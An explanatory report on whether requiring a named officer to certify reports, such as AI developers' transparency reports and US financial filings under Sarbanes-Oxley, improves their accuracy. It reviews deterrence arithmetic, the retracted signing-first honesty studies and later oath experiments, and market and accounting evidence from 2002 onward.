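# Officer certification of AI safety and emissions reports: how sign-off duties work and whether they improve accuracy

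## What an officer's certification is and how it could make a report more accurate

Some laws require a named senior person in an organisation to sign a statement that a report is accurate, or that the organisation complies with a rule. This statement is called a certification, and the person who signs it is the signing officer. The best-known example is in American finance, where chief executives and finance chiefs have signed their companies' annual and quarterly reports since 2002. Similar duties exist in cybersecurity, government IT, emissions reporting and privacy, and lawmakers have begun to consider them for artificial intelligence.

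When a frontier developer (a company that trains AI models above a computing threshold set by law) releases a model, it may publish a transparency report. The report describes the model's uses and limits and gives the results of the company's risk assessments. A law could require the company's chief technology officer to sign it. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have imposed a similar requirement for a compliance statement. Whether signing would make the report more accurate depends largely on what the officer has to do beforehand and how likely a false statement is to be discovered.

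### The parts of a certification

Here is an invented certificate for an invented company.

> I, Dana Reyes, am chief technology officer of Northfield AI. I have read the transparency report for the model Northfield 4. Based on my knowledge, the report is correct on every material point and omits nothing a reader would need to avoid being misled. Northfield ran every evaluation that its safety framework requires before release. Northfield has internal controls that bring evaluation results to my attention, and I checked within the past 90 days that they work. Before signing, I read the full evaluation results and collected a signed statement from each of the 40 people responsible for a part of the report. I understand that I am personally liable for a $5 million penalty if I know any of this to be false.

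A point is material if it is important enough to change a reasonable reader's judgement. An evaluation is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. A safety framework is the developer's published set of rules for assessing and reducing severe risks. Internal controls are the procedures an organisation uses to make sure its records and reports are accurate.

Choosing who signs involves a tradeoff between knowledge of the tests and power over the launch. The engineer who ran the biological-weapons tests knows whether the report describes them correctly but cannot hold back a launch, while the chief executive can but may never have read the results. A chief technology officer has some of each.

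Reyes vouches for accuracy, for compliance and for the existence of controls, and one of these claims can be false while another is true. If Northfield skipped a test that its framework requires and admitted this on page 12, the report is accurate but the claim of compliance is false. If the company ran every test and every number is right, but the results reached Reyes only because a friend on the testing team forwarded them, the claim about controls is false. The next report will probably be less accurate as a result.

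The phrase "based on my knowledge" is a knowledge qualifier, which limits what Reyes vouches for. The limit is reasonable because nobody can personally guarantee the work of several hundred engineers, but it makes ignorance a defence. A certification can be so heavily qualified that an officer who has been told nothing could honestly sign it. *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*, the first 2002 proposal from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US market regulator, would have had officers certify that reports were true "to their knowledge" and contained the important information "of which they are aware".

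Congress closed part of the gap a few weeks later. In section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, as it stands in the U.S. Code (2010), the qualifier covers the statements about accuracy but not the ones about controls. Officers must state without that qualifier that they designed controls to bring material information to them and evaluated those controls within the 90 days before the report. An officer who then claims not to have known that a figure was false has to explain why the controls didn't catch it. According to a law firm's note, Mondaq's *Section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002*, the SEC considers poor disclosure controls punishable even where the company disclosed nothing false.

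The inquiry deserves the closest reading because it determines how much work Reyes must do before she can sign honestly. If the certificate had her confirm only that she read the report, she could sign it after an hour. The 40 statements from her staff take weeks to collect. They are sub-certifications, which are internal statements by subordinates on which a signing officer relies. The penalty determines how much this matters to her personally. Depending on the rule, an officer may be fined, lose a bonus or a job, or, in the criminal versions, go to prison.

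### What an audit and company liability do instead

Two other measures serve a related purpose, and one bill contains both without requiring an officer to certify the transparency report. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representative Jay Obernolte drafted in July, would forbid a frontier developer to knowingly make an inaccurate statement in a transparency report, or to convey a false impression, about any subject the report must cover. Statements that are reasonable and made in good faith would be exempt. The company would pay a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation.

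It is hard to say whether a company knowingly published a false figure if the head of testing knew it was wrong and the executive who approved publication did not. Somebody has to decide whose knowledge counts. A certification settles part of that question in advance, because one named person has stated on record what she knew.

In an independent audit, someone outside the organisation checks its report or its compliance. Under the same bill, large developers would hire a third party every year to examine whether they had followed their own safety frameworks. Neither side could hold a financial interest in the other, the fee could not depend on the result, and the auditors would get unredacted records and access to staff. The lead auditor would sign the findings to vouch for the audit, but that signature would not show whether any executive vouches for the company's own account of its model.

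An outside auditor is more independent than the officer, but the officer is closer to the testing. Reyes sees results as they arrive, can order a second run of a test that looks odd, and can hold the report back. An auditor on a yearly cycle often comes later. The bill would have developers publish a transparency report before or alongside each new model, so a model could be on the market for months before an outsider looked at the tests behind it. But Reyes works for Northfield, probably holds its shares, and has strong reasons to want the launch. The two checks can also help each other. Under the U.S. Code, officers who sign financial reports must tell the auditors about significant deficiencies in controls and any fraud involving management, which gives the auditors somewhere to start.

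### How a signature could make the report truer

Fear of punishment is the mechanism most people think of. The economist Gary Becker gave it its standard form: Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumed that a person commits an offence when the expected benefit is greater than the benefit of using the same time and resources in some other way. For an officer who is indifferent to risk, and who gains nothing by telling the truth, a false signature pays when

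**gain > probability of detection × probability of punishment once detected × penalty**

Suppose a false statement is worth $2 million to Reyes because it gets the model out on time. The penalty is $5 million, the chance that anyone discovers the falsehood is 10%, and the chance that discovery leads to punishment is 20%. The expected penalty is 0.10 × 0.20 × $5 million, or $100,000, which is one-twentieth of what Reyes gains.

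Raising the fine does not look promising, because it would have to exceed $100 million. If the fine stays at $5 million, the product of the two probabilities must exceed 40%, which takes about 65% for each. In Becker's model, a person who is neutral about risk responds equally to a doubling of the probability and a doubling of the penalty, while a person who enjoys risk responds more to the probability. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe the probability matters more, and estimates for seven kinds of felony supported this. It is unclear whether the same is true of technology executives.

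The calculation changes a lot depending on who receives the gain. If the $2 million goes to Northfield and Reyes's share through bonus and stock is less than 5%, she gains under $100,000, and the same weak enforcement is enough to deter her. This is the best argument for penalizing a person rather than a company, though it assumes the company does not quietly pay her fine.

Enforcement of the best-known certification rule seems closer to weak than strong. Marc and A.B. Steinberg, in the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Unflexed Muscle* (2025), counted fewer than two dozen SEC actions against chief executives and finance chiefs for false certifications from 2020 to 2024. The agency brought 784 enforcement actions of all kinds in fiscal 2023 alone. Nobody knows how many false certifications there were, so the count can't show how likely punishment is, but an officer who read it would not think the chance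 was high. Braithwaite (2022), in *Maximal Accountability with Minimally Sufficient Punishment*, reports other scholars' conclusion that deterrence is close to zero where detection is rare and the expected punishment is small compared with the benefit. He finds little evidence that punishing companies deters them, and much stronger evidence for detecting offences and responding with a mix of measures.

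A certification could improve even an honestly written report, because it gives the officer a reason to look for mistakes. In 2022 the US Justice Department announced that it would consider certifications from companies settling criminal cases. The law firm Davis Polk promptly advised clients, in *DOJ announces compliance certifications to be considered*, that executives should have enough supporting documents in hand before they signed. Gathering those documents can expose mistakes, because sometimes they will not match the report's text.

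Suppose each of Reyes's 40 sub-certifications has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. On average two will be wrong, and the chance that all 40 are right is about 13% (0.95^40). If her staff recheck the statements and catch half the errors, each is right 97.5% of the time and the chance that all 40 are right rises to 36%. If they catch four errors in five, it rises to 67%. To reach 95%, they would have to catch enough errors to make each statement about 99.9% reliable.

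The 13% figure assumes that errors are independent, but errors in a technical report often share a cause, such as a faulty test program that several teams used. The chance of a clean set is then better than 13%, but when something does go wrong, many sections are wrong together, and 40 signatures give a false sense of how much checking took place. The improvement in accuracy comes from the rechecking, since Reyes can collect the 40 statements, believe them all, and truthfully sign "based on my knowledge" while the report is very probably wrong somewhere. Not every such error will be material.

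A signature also leaves a record of who was responsible, which large organisations often lose. Buell, a law professor at Duke, describes a "responsibility gap" in one serious case of corporate wrongdoing after another. *Accountability Sinks*, a post on the blog 250bpm, borrows a term from the writer Dan Davies for one way this happens, in which a formal process replaces human judgement and nobody has made a decision. The post gives the example of a couple who take turns washing the dishes. When one falls ill, the dishes pile up because it is not the other's turn. Similarly, a model release can pass through a testing team, a policy team, a legal review and a launch committee without anyone having decided to release it. The law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn points out in *SOX302 Certifications* (2020) that certification makes it difficult for officers to disclaim knowledge of what the company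 disclosed. This also raises the second probability in the deterrence sum, since a prosecutor has less to prove.

The last mechanism is that certification gives the officer leverage over colleagues. Suppose Reyes wants another week to repeat a test, but the head of sales wants to publish on Thursday. Because the report cannot go out without her signature, she can refuse to sign until she has seen the new results, rather than only offer an opinion. *Assistant Attorney General Kenneth A. Polite Jr. Delivers Remarks* makes this the main case for the Justice Department's policy. Polite, who then ran the department's Criminal Division and had earlier been a chief compliance officer, told an audience of compliance staff that the requirement was "not punitive in nature" and would give them "data, access, and voice", as well as a chance to raise concerns before they certified.

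Six months later, another prosecutor, Alixandra Smith of the US Attorney's Office in Brooklyn, instead described the same certifications as a tool for holding individuals accountable, according to JD Supra's *DOJ Corporate Compliance Certifications Appear to Be Here to Stay*. The two accounts are compatible, because Reyes's refusal is credible when she is the one who would be held accountable. But she loses her leverage if the company can get someone more willing to sign instead, so it matters whether the law specifies which officer must sign.

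### How it could fail

The officer may sign without checking the report. Fairfax (2002) raised this worry as soon as the American finance rule existed, arguing in *Form over Substance?* that the certification requirement might be only symbolic. Braithwaite uses the word "ritualism" for compliance work done only for show, and gives the example of consultants who brought checklists to Australian nursing homes that demanded no lasting improvement in care. Sub-certification is prone to this. Reyes relies on 40 people, each of whom relies on a few more, and everyone in the chain could sign because someone below them had signed, without anyone opening the test results.

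A careful officer can also make a report less informative by hedging. Suppose the draft says "Northfield 4 does not help novices build biological weapons," and Reyes's lawyers change it to "The evaluations we conducted did not identify evidence of significant assistance to novices." The second sentence is much harder to prove false, but a reader learns less from it because it would be equally true if the evaluations were poor. The report has improved if we count only false statements, so a test of whether certification works has to measure how much a report discloses as well as how often it is wrong. Rules about content help somewhat. The U.S. House of Representatives bill would require a developer to include every catastrophic-risk assessment made under its framework, together with the results. The developer could still redact some of that, for instance to protect trade secrets, and would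 still choose the wording.

The wrong person may also take the blame. Lexchin, who writes on the drug industry, cites a 1984 book in which Braithwaite reported that two American pharmaceutical executives told him they had held the title of "vice-president responsible for going to jail". Their companies had chosen in advance who would answer for any crime. In Corporate Crime Reporter's *Laurent Cohen-Tanugi on Scapegoating in Corporate Crime Cases*, Cohen-Tanugi says that senior managers order wrongdoing more or less openly, or build it into the business model, and junior executives carry it out. Prosecutors and management then both need individuals to punish, and may settle on people who were not ultimately responsible.

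Sub-certifications can make this easier. If a figure turns out to be false, Reyes can produce the testing lead's signed statement and point to the knowledge qualifier in her own. A legislator could respond by making her liable for the error whether or not she knew of it. American criminal law has a precedent in the responsible corporate officer doctrine, which in limited circumstances allows a court to punish an executive who neither took part in a subordinate's offence nor knew of it. Hasnas (2019), in *The Real Danger of the Responsibility Surplus*, argues that extending this doctrine would fail to reduce corporate crime and would probably increase it. He objects to liability for other people's offences, whereas a signing officer answers for her own statement. His objection is strongest against a certificate with no knowledge qualifier, and fairly weak against one that makes Reyes liable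 only for what she knew.

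## Experiments on whether signing a statement makes people more honest

Signing a promise of honesty may also make people more reluctant to lie, even when nobody would catch them. If so, certification would do some good even where enforcement is weak, and lawmakers could improve it simply by changing the wording or moving the signature. Psychologists have tested this on more than 27,000 people. The most famous result came from fabricated data, and the best remaining evidence supports a modest effect from promises people make before they report.

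### The car-insurance study

*Signing at the Beginning Makes Ethics Salient and Decreases Dishonest Self-reports* (Shu, Mazar and colleagues, 2012) argued that most forms ask for a signature too late. According to the paper, people who lie on a form have already excused the lie to themselves by the time they reach the bottom, so signing a promise to be honest there changes nothing. Moving the promise to the top would bring morality to mind before they answer.

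Their largest test was at a car insurer in the southeastern United States, which asked customers to report the current odometer reading of each insured car. Customers had a reason to understate it, because fewer miles meant a lower premium. Half signed the statement "I promise that the information I am providing is true" at the end of the form, as usual, and the other half signed it at the top.

The researchers had 13,488 completed forms covering 20,741 cars, and they subtracted each car's previous reading from the new one. Customers who signed at the top appeared to have driven 26,098 miles per car, compared with 23,671 for those who signed at the bottom. The researchers estimated that this difference of about 2,428 miles, or 10%, was worth at least $48 a year per car in premiums.

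In two laboratory experiments, people who signed at the top of a form reported more honestly than people who signed at the bottom. In the larger one, 101 students and university employees solved number puzzles for $1 each and reported their own scores on a mock tax form, while a hidden code let the researchers look up the true scores. Of those who signed at the top, 37% overstated their scores, compared with 79% of those who signed at the bottom and 64% of those who signed nothing. Taken at face value, this result suggested that certification would not make reports more honest, because officers sign after their staff have written the report, and signing at the end was no better than not signing.

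### The replications and the fabricated data

Three researchers, one of whom was an author of the original study, later tried to extend the finding to online forms and failed. They then invited the other original authors to join them. *Signing at the beginning versus at the end does not decrease dishonesty* (Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, 2020) reports six experiments with 5,794 people in total. In the first five, with 408 to 2,522 participants each, people rolled dice or unscrambled words and reported their own results for money. Some of the scrambled words had no solution, so anyone who claimed to have solved too many was lying. People who signed first cheated about as much as people who signed last.

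The sixth experiment repeated the puzzles and the tax form with 1,235 people. That sample gave an 80% chance of detecting an effect one-seventh the size of the original, but the researchers found no effect. They advised governments to stop using the method. One local government had already spent six months and $15,000 of staff time trying to move a signature box.

None of this settles whether signing at the end is better than not signing at all, because nearly all the new experiments compared two positions for the signature. Kristal and colleagues said they had too little evidence to judge.

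Kristal and colleagues noticed that the two groups in the insurance data differed before anyone had signed anything. Cars in one group averaged 75,035 miles and those in the other 59,693, a gap six times as large as the effect that made the study famous. Random assignment would almost never produce such a gap between groups of several thousand people, so they suspected that the assignment had failed, and they posted the data online.

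A group of anonymous researchers downloaded the file and found a worse problem, which they described in 2021 in a joint post with the research blog Data Colada. Most people drive a moderate amount, and a few drive very little or a great deal. In this file, every distance from 0 to 50,000 miles was about equally common, and nobody had driven further. Customers tend to round their odometer readings, and the older readings contained many round numbers, but the new ones contained no more round numbers than chance would produce. A random number generator would produce both patterns. Half of the older readings for customers' first cars were also in a different font, and they looked like copies of the other half with a random number of up to 1,000 added to each.

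Data Colada concluded that someone had fabricated the data, but could not tell from the file who had done it. Dan Ariely of Duke University was the only author in contact with the insurer, so the fabricator could have been Ariely, someone in his laboratory or someone at the company. The journal retracted the paper, so the insurance study no longer counts as evidence for signing first. The fabrication does not show that signing first is ineffective, and the case against it depends on the replications.

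*Data Falsificada (Part 1)* (Uri, Joe and Leif, 2023) examined the larger laboratory experiment using a record that Excel keeps of the order in which it calculates formulas. The record suggested that someone had moved several participants by hand from one experimental group to another, and the suspicious rows showed an enormous effect in the predicted direction. The post attributed this to a different person from whoever fabricated the insurance data, and said that Francesca Gino, later a professor at Harvard Business School, was the only author involved in collecting and analysing the data for the laboratory experiment. Gino rejects the allegation in *Refutation of Data Colada Claims about the 2012 PNAS Paper*.

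Gino sued Harvard in 2023, and Harvard revoked her tenure in 2025. In November 2026 a federal judge ruled for the university on all eight of her claims without deciding whether she had committed misconduct (Chavez, 2026, *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*). She has asked him to reconsider one claim, for breach of contract (Chavez and Devine Guzmán, 2026, *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*). Harvard is still suing her for defamation and alleges that she offered a falsified dataset in her defence. Its forensic expert concluded that someone had backdated the file from 2023 to 2010 (Simonsohn, 2026, *Metadata Falsificada*).

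In September 2026, a psychology journal retracted another of Ariely's papers, a 2002 study of procrastination, after Data Colada found signs of tampering (Retraction Watch, *Procrastination study by Duke’s Dan Ariely retracted*, 2026). Ariely says the surviving records and his memory are not enough to explain the anomalies (Ynetnews, *Influential Dan Ariely study retracted after researchers flag possible data manipulation*, 2026).

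### Oaths taken before reporting

Moving a signature up the page is a very small change, and a promise in stronger or more specific words might do more. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest test of this, which compared 21 oaths with no oath among 21,506 people in Britain and the United States. Ariely was one of the many co-authors and helped with the design and funding, but the preprint, *I Solemnly Swear I’m Up To Good* (2024), lists only Zickfeld as having managed and analysed the data.

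Participants earned a little money in a sorting task and then reported their income, on which they paid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They could report less than they had earned and keep the difference. Each oath group had roughly 1,000 people, who agreed to the oath either before the task or just before reporting, by ticking a box or retyping the words rather than by signing.

| What people promised or acknowledged | Average share of income reported | People who under-reported |
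|---|---|---|
| No oath | 82.3% | 31.3% |
| To give honest information in the study (the plain oath) | 85.0% | 27.5% |
| To give honest information about their final income from the sorting task | 89.7% | 18.5% |
| The plain oath, and that misreporting is forbidden | 89.4% | 21.5% |
| The plain oath, and that dishonesty takes money from the Red Cross | 88.5% | 22.2% |
| The plain oath, and that dishonest reporting is fraudulent | 88.2% | 22.2% |
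| The plain oath, sworn on their honour | 84.5% | 28.1% |
| The plain oath, to earn the trust of fellow citizens | 82.7% | 28.8% |

Ten of the 21 oaths did better than having no oath by a statistically significant margin, with estimated gains of 4.5 to 8.5 percentage points. The most effective oath named the exact figure that people were about to report. Its estimated gain falls from 8.5 points to 7.4 after correcting for luck, which usually inflates the best of 21 results somewhat. That oath also cut the share of tax lost from 21.9% to 11.6%. Oaths that appealed to honour, character and trust had little effect.

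The wording may matter less than the table suggests. The plain oath was not among the ten winners, but no other oath did significantly better than it after correction for 20 comparisons. The researchers also did not test whether people would have been just as honest after reading the same sentence without promising anything. "Misreporting is forbidden" is information as well as a promise, and perhaps the information made people more honest.

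Predicting which wording will work is apparently hard. The researchers voted to select 20 oaths from 98 suggestions, but their forecasts of how the oaths would rank had a correlation of only 0.07 with the results. A legislator choosing between two forms of certificate probably shouldn't rely on intuition either.

The oaths had an average effect of 3.9 points, which is modest but fits earlier work. Zickfeld and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 124 effects in which oaths, pledges and honour codes increased honesty by 0.27 standard deviations. That estimate fell to as little as 0.14 after corrections for journals' tendency to publish positive results.

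### Trials on real government forms

There is less evidence from public administration, and it is less encouraging. Kristal and colleagues describe a trial by a British local authority, reported in 2012, that found no significant difference between signing at the top of a form and signing at the bottom. In a 2017 study in Guatemala, adding a signature prompt before people filled in a tax form did not increase tax collection either. The prompt appeared in a pop-up box like those that check whether a visitor is human, so many taxpayers may have clicked through it without much thought. Zickfeld and colleagues describe the results of field studies of oaths against tax evasion, insurance fraud and cheating in exams as mixed or null.

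The only reported success is also the trial closest to corporate reporting. Companies that sell to the US government pay a fee based on the sales they report, and the General Services Administration, a federal purchasing agency, tried putting a signature at the top of the reporting form. The median sales figure that vendors reported rose. But the Association for Psychological Science's *Signature Honesty* reports that the form already required a signature at the end, while Kristal and colleagues say the comparison form had no signature prompt, so it is unclear whether the trial moved a signature or added one. Kristal and colleagues also found no statistics beyond the direction of the change, which makes the result weak evidence.

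### What carries over to an officer

*Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior* (2025), from IESE Business School, where one of the study's co-authors teaches, applies the oath results to business. But the study's participants were playing an online game, and the totals in the preprint imply that the average person could gain less than 25 pence by reporting no income. In Kristal and colleagues' experiments, the extra money at stake was $50 or less. Dana Reyes, the invented technology chief, stood to gain far more from a false statement, $2 million, and no result here shows whether a promise would restrain her.

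The participants also knew the truth, since each reported only their own actions. Reyes vouches for the work of several hundred people, and she will not know about many of the errors in her report. Suppose the draft contains two deliberate errors and eight honest mistakes. The best oath reduced the number of people who under-reported by about 40%. If it worked equally well on Northfield's staff, it would remove an average of 0.8 of the two deliberate errors, whereas a recheck that caught half of the honest mistakes would remove four.

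Officer certification also differs from the large study in timing. Every oath in the study came before the report, and people who took it just before reporting complied slightly more than people who took it earlier (87.4% against 85.0%). An officer signs after the report is finished, so her staff would have to remove any lie already in it.

Legal advice probably makes the wording less effective too, because the most successful oath was specific and a careful lawyer will want Reyes to promise as little as possible. In the original laboratory experiment, people signed a statement close to an officer's certificate, declaring their return correct "to the best of my knowledge and belief". Kristal and colleagues found that people cheated equally often whether they signed it before or after reporting.

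Zickfeld and colleagues suggest that appeals to trust and reputation failed because participants were anonymous, and that such appeals might work better on decisions made in public. It is plausible that they would work better on Reyes, whose name would be on a published document, but this is untested. She would also sign a new certificate with every model, whereas the participants took their oath once, and nobody knows how quickly the effect wears off.

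The results apply more naturally to the people below her. The engineer who ran the biological-weapons tests knows what they showed and reports on her own work, much as the participants did. Before she writes her section, Northfield could ask her to promise to report the result of every test she ran, including the ones that went badly. This would cost almost nothing. Low cost is also the researchers' main argument for oaths, which the British Psychological Society quotes them calling "low-key, cost-effective interventions". They did not compare oaths with audits or penalties, so the low cost is a reason to add a promise to those checks but little evidence that it could replace them.

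## Financial reports certified by chief executives and finance chiefs

Officers of American listed companies have far more at stake than the people in those experiments, and they have been certifying financial reports since the summer of 2002. Accountants and economists have studied how share prices, reported profits and warnings about weak controls changed afterwards. Several found improvements, but it is hard to show that the signatures caused them.

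Enron, an energy trading company, went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated its profits for several years. Jeffrey Skilling, its chief executive until that August, told Congress he had believed the company was in good financial health when he left. On 25 June 2002 the telecoms company WorldCom announced that it had recorded about $3.8 billion of running costs as investments, which made it look profitable when it was losing money.

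Officials were discussing certification before WorldCom's announcement. According to Hirtle (2003), in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs*, President Bush had included the idea in a ten-point plan for corporate reform, and SEC chairman Harvey Pitt said on 24 May that the agency was considering it. Certification became a duty at every listed company about two months after WorldCom's announcement.

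### The sworn statements of August 2002

Two days after the WorldCom news, the SEC ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of companies with annual revenue above $1.2 billion to file statements under oath. In the SEC's form, *Statement Under Oath of Principal Executive Officer and Principal Financial Officer* (2002), officers swore that "to the best of my knowledge" the latest annual report, and the main filings since then, contained no untrue statement of a material fact and left out nothing needed to keep them from being misleading. They also had to say whether they had reviewed the statement with the board's audit committee.

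An officer who could not swear to this had to swear to the reasons instead, and the SEC published both kinds of statement. This left little room to hedge. The SEC's staff told officers in *Frequently Asked Questions About Commission Order No. 4-460* (2002) not to change the form. Even an officer who accidentally left one of the company's filings off the list might be classed as not having certified.

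The SEC estimated that each response would take an average of about 25 hours. That is enough time to reread the reports and question the people who wrote them, but far too little to check the accounts of a company with more than $1.2 billion in revenue. As Hirtle notes, the order specified no penalty for a false statement, although the general penalties of securities law presumably applied.

Most companies had until 14 August. In a letter to the SEC enclosing a study written with David Lont, Griffin (2003) counted 695 companies with that deadline, of which 631 met it. Only 334 had fully complied with the rules by the end of the next day, and the rest needed further analysis or information. Other researchers' counts differed slightly, and according to Hirtle more than 95% of the companies certified on time. Those that failed to certify were all in bankruptcy proceedings or already had well-publicized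 accounting problems.

So the order revealed almost nothing new to investors. At least one of the remaining reports was false, though the others may have been accurate. Richard Scrushy, chief executive of the hospital company HealthSouth, swore to his company's figures that August during one of the largest accounting frauds of the period.

### What officers sign now

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act while the sworn statements were still coming in, and the president signed it on 30 July. Section 302 told the SEC to make certification a permanent duty for the top executive and top finance officer of every company that files reports with it. The rules took effect on 29 August. As Goulston & Storrs' *Summary of SEC Final Rules on CEO/CFO Certifications* explains, each officer certifies six separate matters. In plain words, they are:

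1. The officer has reviewed the report.
2. Based on the officer's knowledge, the report contains no untrue statement of a material fact and omits nothing material that would make it misleading.
3. Based on the officer's knowledge, the financial statements fairly present the company's financial condition, results and cash flows.
4. The signing officers are responsible for the company's disclosure controls. They have designed these controls to bring material information to their attention, evaluated how well they work, and published their conclusions.
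5. The signing officers have told the auditors and the audit committee about significant deficiencies in internal controls. They have also reported any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in those controls.
6. The report discloses whether the controls have changed significantly since the evaluation.

The third item does not mention accounting rules, so an officer cannot defend a misleading report merely by showing that every entry followed them. A company can often use a permitted treatment for each transaction and still give readers a false idea of its overall finances.

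The last three items are about the company rather than the report, and they require most of the work. For the first few reports, officers had to certify only the first three items. In 2003 the SEC merged the sixth item into the fourth and moved the evaluation to the end of the reporting period, but the certificate has otherwise hardly changed. *Certification of disclosure in annual and quarterly reports*, in the eCFR, an online edition of federal rules, shows the duty still in force in August 2026. The duty also applies to the annual reports of foreign companies that file with the SEC.

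Section 906 added a second, much shorter certificate under criminal law. The U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* (2021) requires the chief executive and finance chief to attach a written statement to every periodic report that contains financial statements. They must certify that the report complies with the securities law on periodic reports and fairly presents the company's condition and results. An officer who signs knowing that this is false faces a fine of up to $1 million and up to 10 years in prison. The maximum rises to $5 million and 20 years if the officer does so "willfully".

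The criminal certificate has no phrase such as "based on my knowledge", but prosecutors must still prove that the officer knew the report was deficient. Section 906 also does not cover controls, so an officer who falsely claims to have evaluated them in a report whose numbers are correct has broken the civil rule but probably not the criminal one.

### Checking the controls

Section 404, which turned out to be the expensive part of the law, requires management to assess the company's internal controls over financial reporting each year and publish the result. If there is a reasonable possibility that the controls would miss a material error, the company has a material weakness and must report it. At larger companies, the outside auditor must also test the controls and give an opinion on them. Before the Act, auditors mostly tested the finished accounts. Under section 404, they also test the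 process that produces them. For example, they may check whether someone independent of the sales team actually confirms that a customer has received the goods before the company records the sale.

The requirement began in November 2004, more than two years after the first certificates. Auditors originally gave two opinions, one on the controls and one on management's assessment of them. Yeager (2007), in *FSU researcher*, reports that the SEC dropped one of the two in 2007 as part of an effort to reduce costs.

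The Act does not require sub-certifications, but large companies soon built chains of them. Typically, the accountant in charge of a subsidiary's books signs a statement each quarter that the figures are complete, that the listed controls operated, and that the subsidiary has disclosed any unusual contracts or suspected fraud. The head of the division collects these statements and signs another, which goes to the group's chief accountant and then to the two officers who sign for the company. A disclosure committee, which the SEC recommended in 2002, usually reviews any exceptions the signers have noted.

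The exceptions are valuable because they give the finance chief something to investigate, as in "correct, except that we have not reconciled the inventory in Ohio". The chain works less well when the pressure to misreport comes from the top. A subsidiary's accountant then has to report a missed profit target to the people who set it, and depends on those same people for promotion.

### Did investors believe the signatures?

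The sworn statements of August 2002 are attractive to researchers because officers signed on known dates. If a signature tells investors something reassuring, the share price should rise when it arrives. Researchers test this with an event study, which compares each share's movement with what one would expect from the movement of the market:

**abnormal return = actual return − return expected given the market's movement that day**

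In *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?*, Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem (2002) examined 688 companies subject to the August certification deadline. They found no abnormal returns for companies that certified, none for the others after the deadline, and no significant change in trading volume or volatility. Yeager quotes Haslem's explanation that the market "had already sorted out which were good or bad". Haslem concluded that the requirement imposed costs without much benefit.

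That conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Prices react only to new information, so the result shows that investors learned little from the certificates. This is unsurprising, since nearly everyone signed and the exceptions were already notorious. The result does not show whether officers corrected mistakes before signing.

Griffin and Lont also disputed the result itself. The average abnormal return can be zero even when investors respond strongly, for example if half the shares rise by 2% and half fall by 2%. They therefore measured the size of each price movement, regardless of direction. On this measure, price movements were unusually large when the SEC issued its order, when Congress passed the Act and when companies first filed certificates. They argued that the earlier study had missed this partly because it included the event days in its measure of normal volatility and did not allow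 for companies that announced profits at about the same time.

Higher volatility is doubtful evidence of success, however. Griffin thought investors were uncertain, and perhaps confused, about what the new duties would cost, and warned that companies' cost of capital would rise if the uncertainty persisted. The effect was greater at smaller companies.

Chang, Chen and colleagues (2006), in *CEOs'/CFOs' Swearing by the Numbers*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the same order. Companies that certified by the deadline had positive abnormal returns on average, and the gap between the prices at which traders would buy and sell their shares narrowed. This gap tends to be wide when traders fear that others know more than they do. Returns were higher for companies under investigation, for clients of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, and for companies that were aggressive about when they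 recorded revenue. This pattern makes sense if sworn statements help most where investors have the most doubt.

Hirtle found something similar at banks, whose loans and trading positions are hard for outsiders to value. All 40 bank holding companies in the study certified, and their shares gained a statistically insignificant 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points on the day they did so. But the first two banks to certify, on 31 July, gained over 2 points, and banks that had not yet certified also rose that day, apparently because investors guessed they would follow. Adding each bank's return on 31 July to its return on its own certification day gave a total gain of 0.85 to 1 point.

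A gain of this size implies that investors had only modest doubts beforehand. If they had seen a 3% chance that a bank could not certify its reports, and expected its shares to fall by 30% in that case, removing the doubt would raise the share price by about 0.9%.

The total depends heavily on 31 July, the day after the president signed the Act, which is one reason for caution. Hirtle checked whether something else had lifted bank shares by looking at the 25 next-largest banks, which the SEC's order did not cover. Those banks had no significant abnormal returns on the same days, while the smaller certifying banks did. This is fairly good evidence that the order itself mattered to bank investors. Analysts' forecasts for the certifying banks also varied less in the following year.

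### Did reported profits become more honest?

Share prices reflect what investors believe, which can be wrong. Other researchers looked for signs of manipulation in the accounts, mostly by studying accruals, the difference between profit and cash flow. If a company delivers goods in December and the customer pays in March, the sale adds to December's profit before any money arrives. Most accruals are legitimate, but they depend on judgement, and a manager who needs another $1 million of profit can report it by assuming that more customers will pay their bills.

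Cohen, Dey and Lys (2004), in *Real and Accrual-based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes Oxley Periods*, a study they later extended, examined 8,157 non-financial companies from 1987 to 2005, with 87,217 annual observations. For each industry and year they estimated the accruals one would expect from a company's growth and equipment:

**accruals ÷ assets = k₁ × (1 ÷ assets) + k₂ × (change in revenue ÷ assets) + k₃ × (property and equipment ÷ assets) + remainder**

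Here "assets" means total assets a year earlier, and the k's are numbers chosen to fit the data. After adjusting for sales on credit, the researchers treated the part of a company's accruals that this formula did not explain as discretionary, and used its size as a measure of manipulation. The measure is rough because a merger or a large write-off also produces unusual accruals. Still, all but one of the companies in the accounting scandals had extremely high values in 2000 and 2001. The researchers also estimated the formula separately for each year, so if a whole industry inflated its profits in the same way, some of the inflation would look normal.

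Discretionary accruals grew from 1987, jumped in 2000 and 2001, and fell significantly after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. The fall was about three times as large for accruals that raised profits as for those that lowered them, which is consistent with officers having become afraid of overstating profits.

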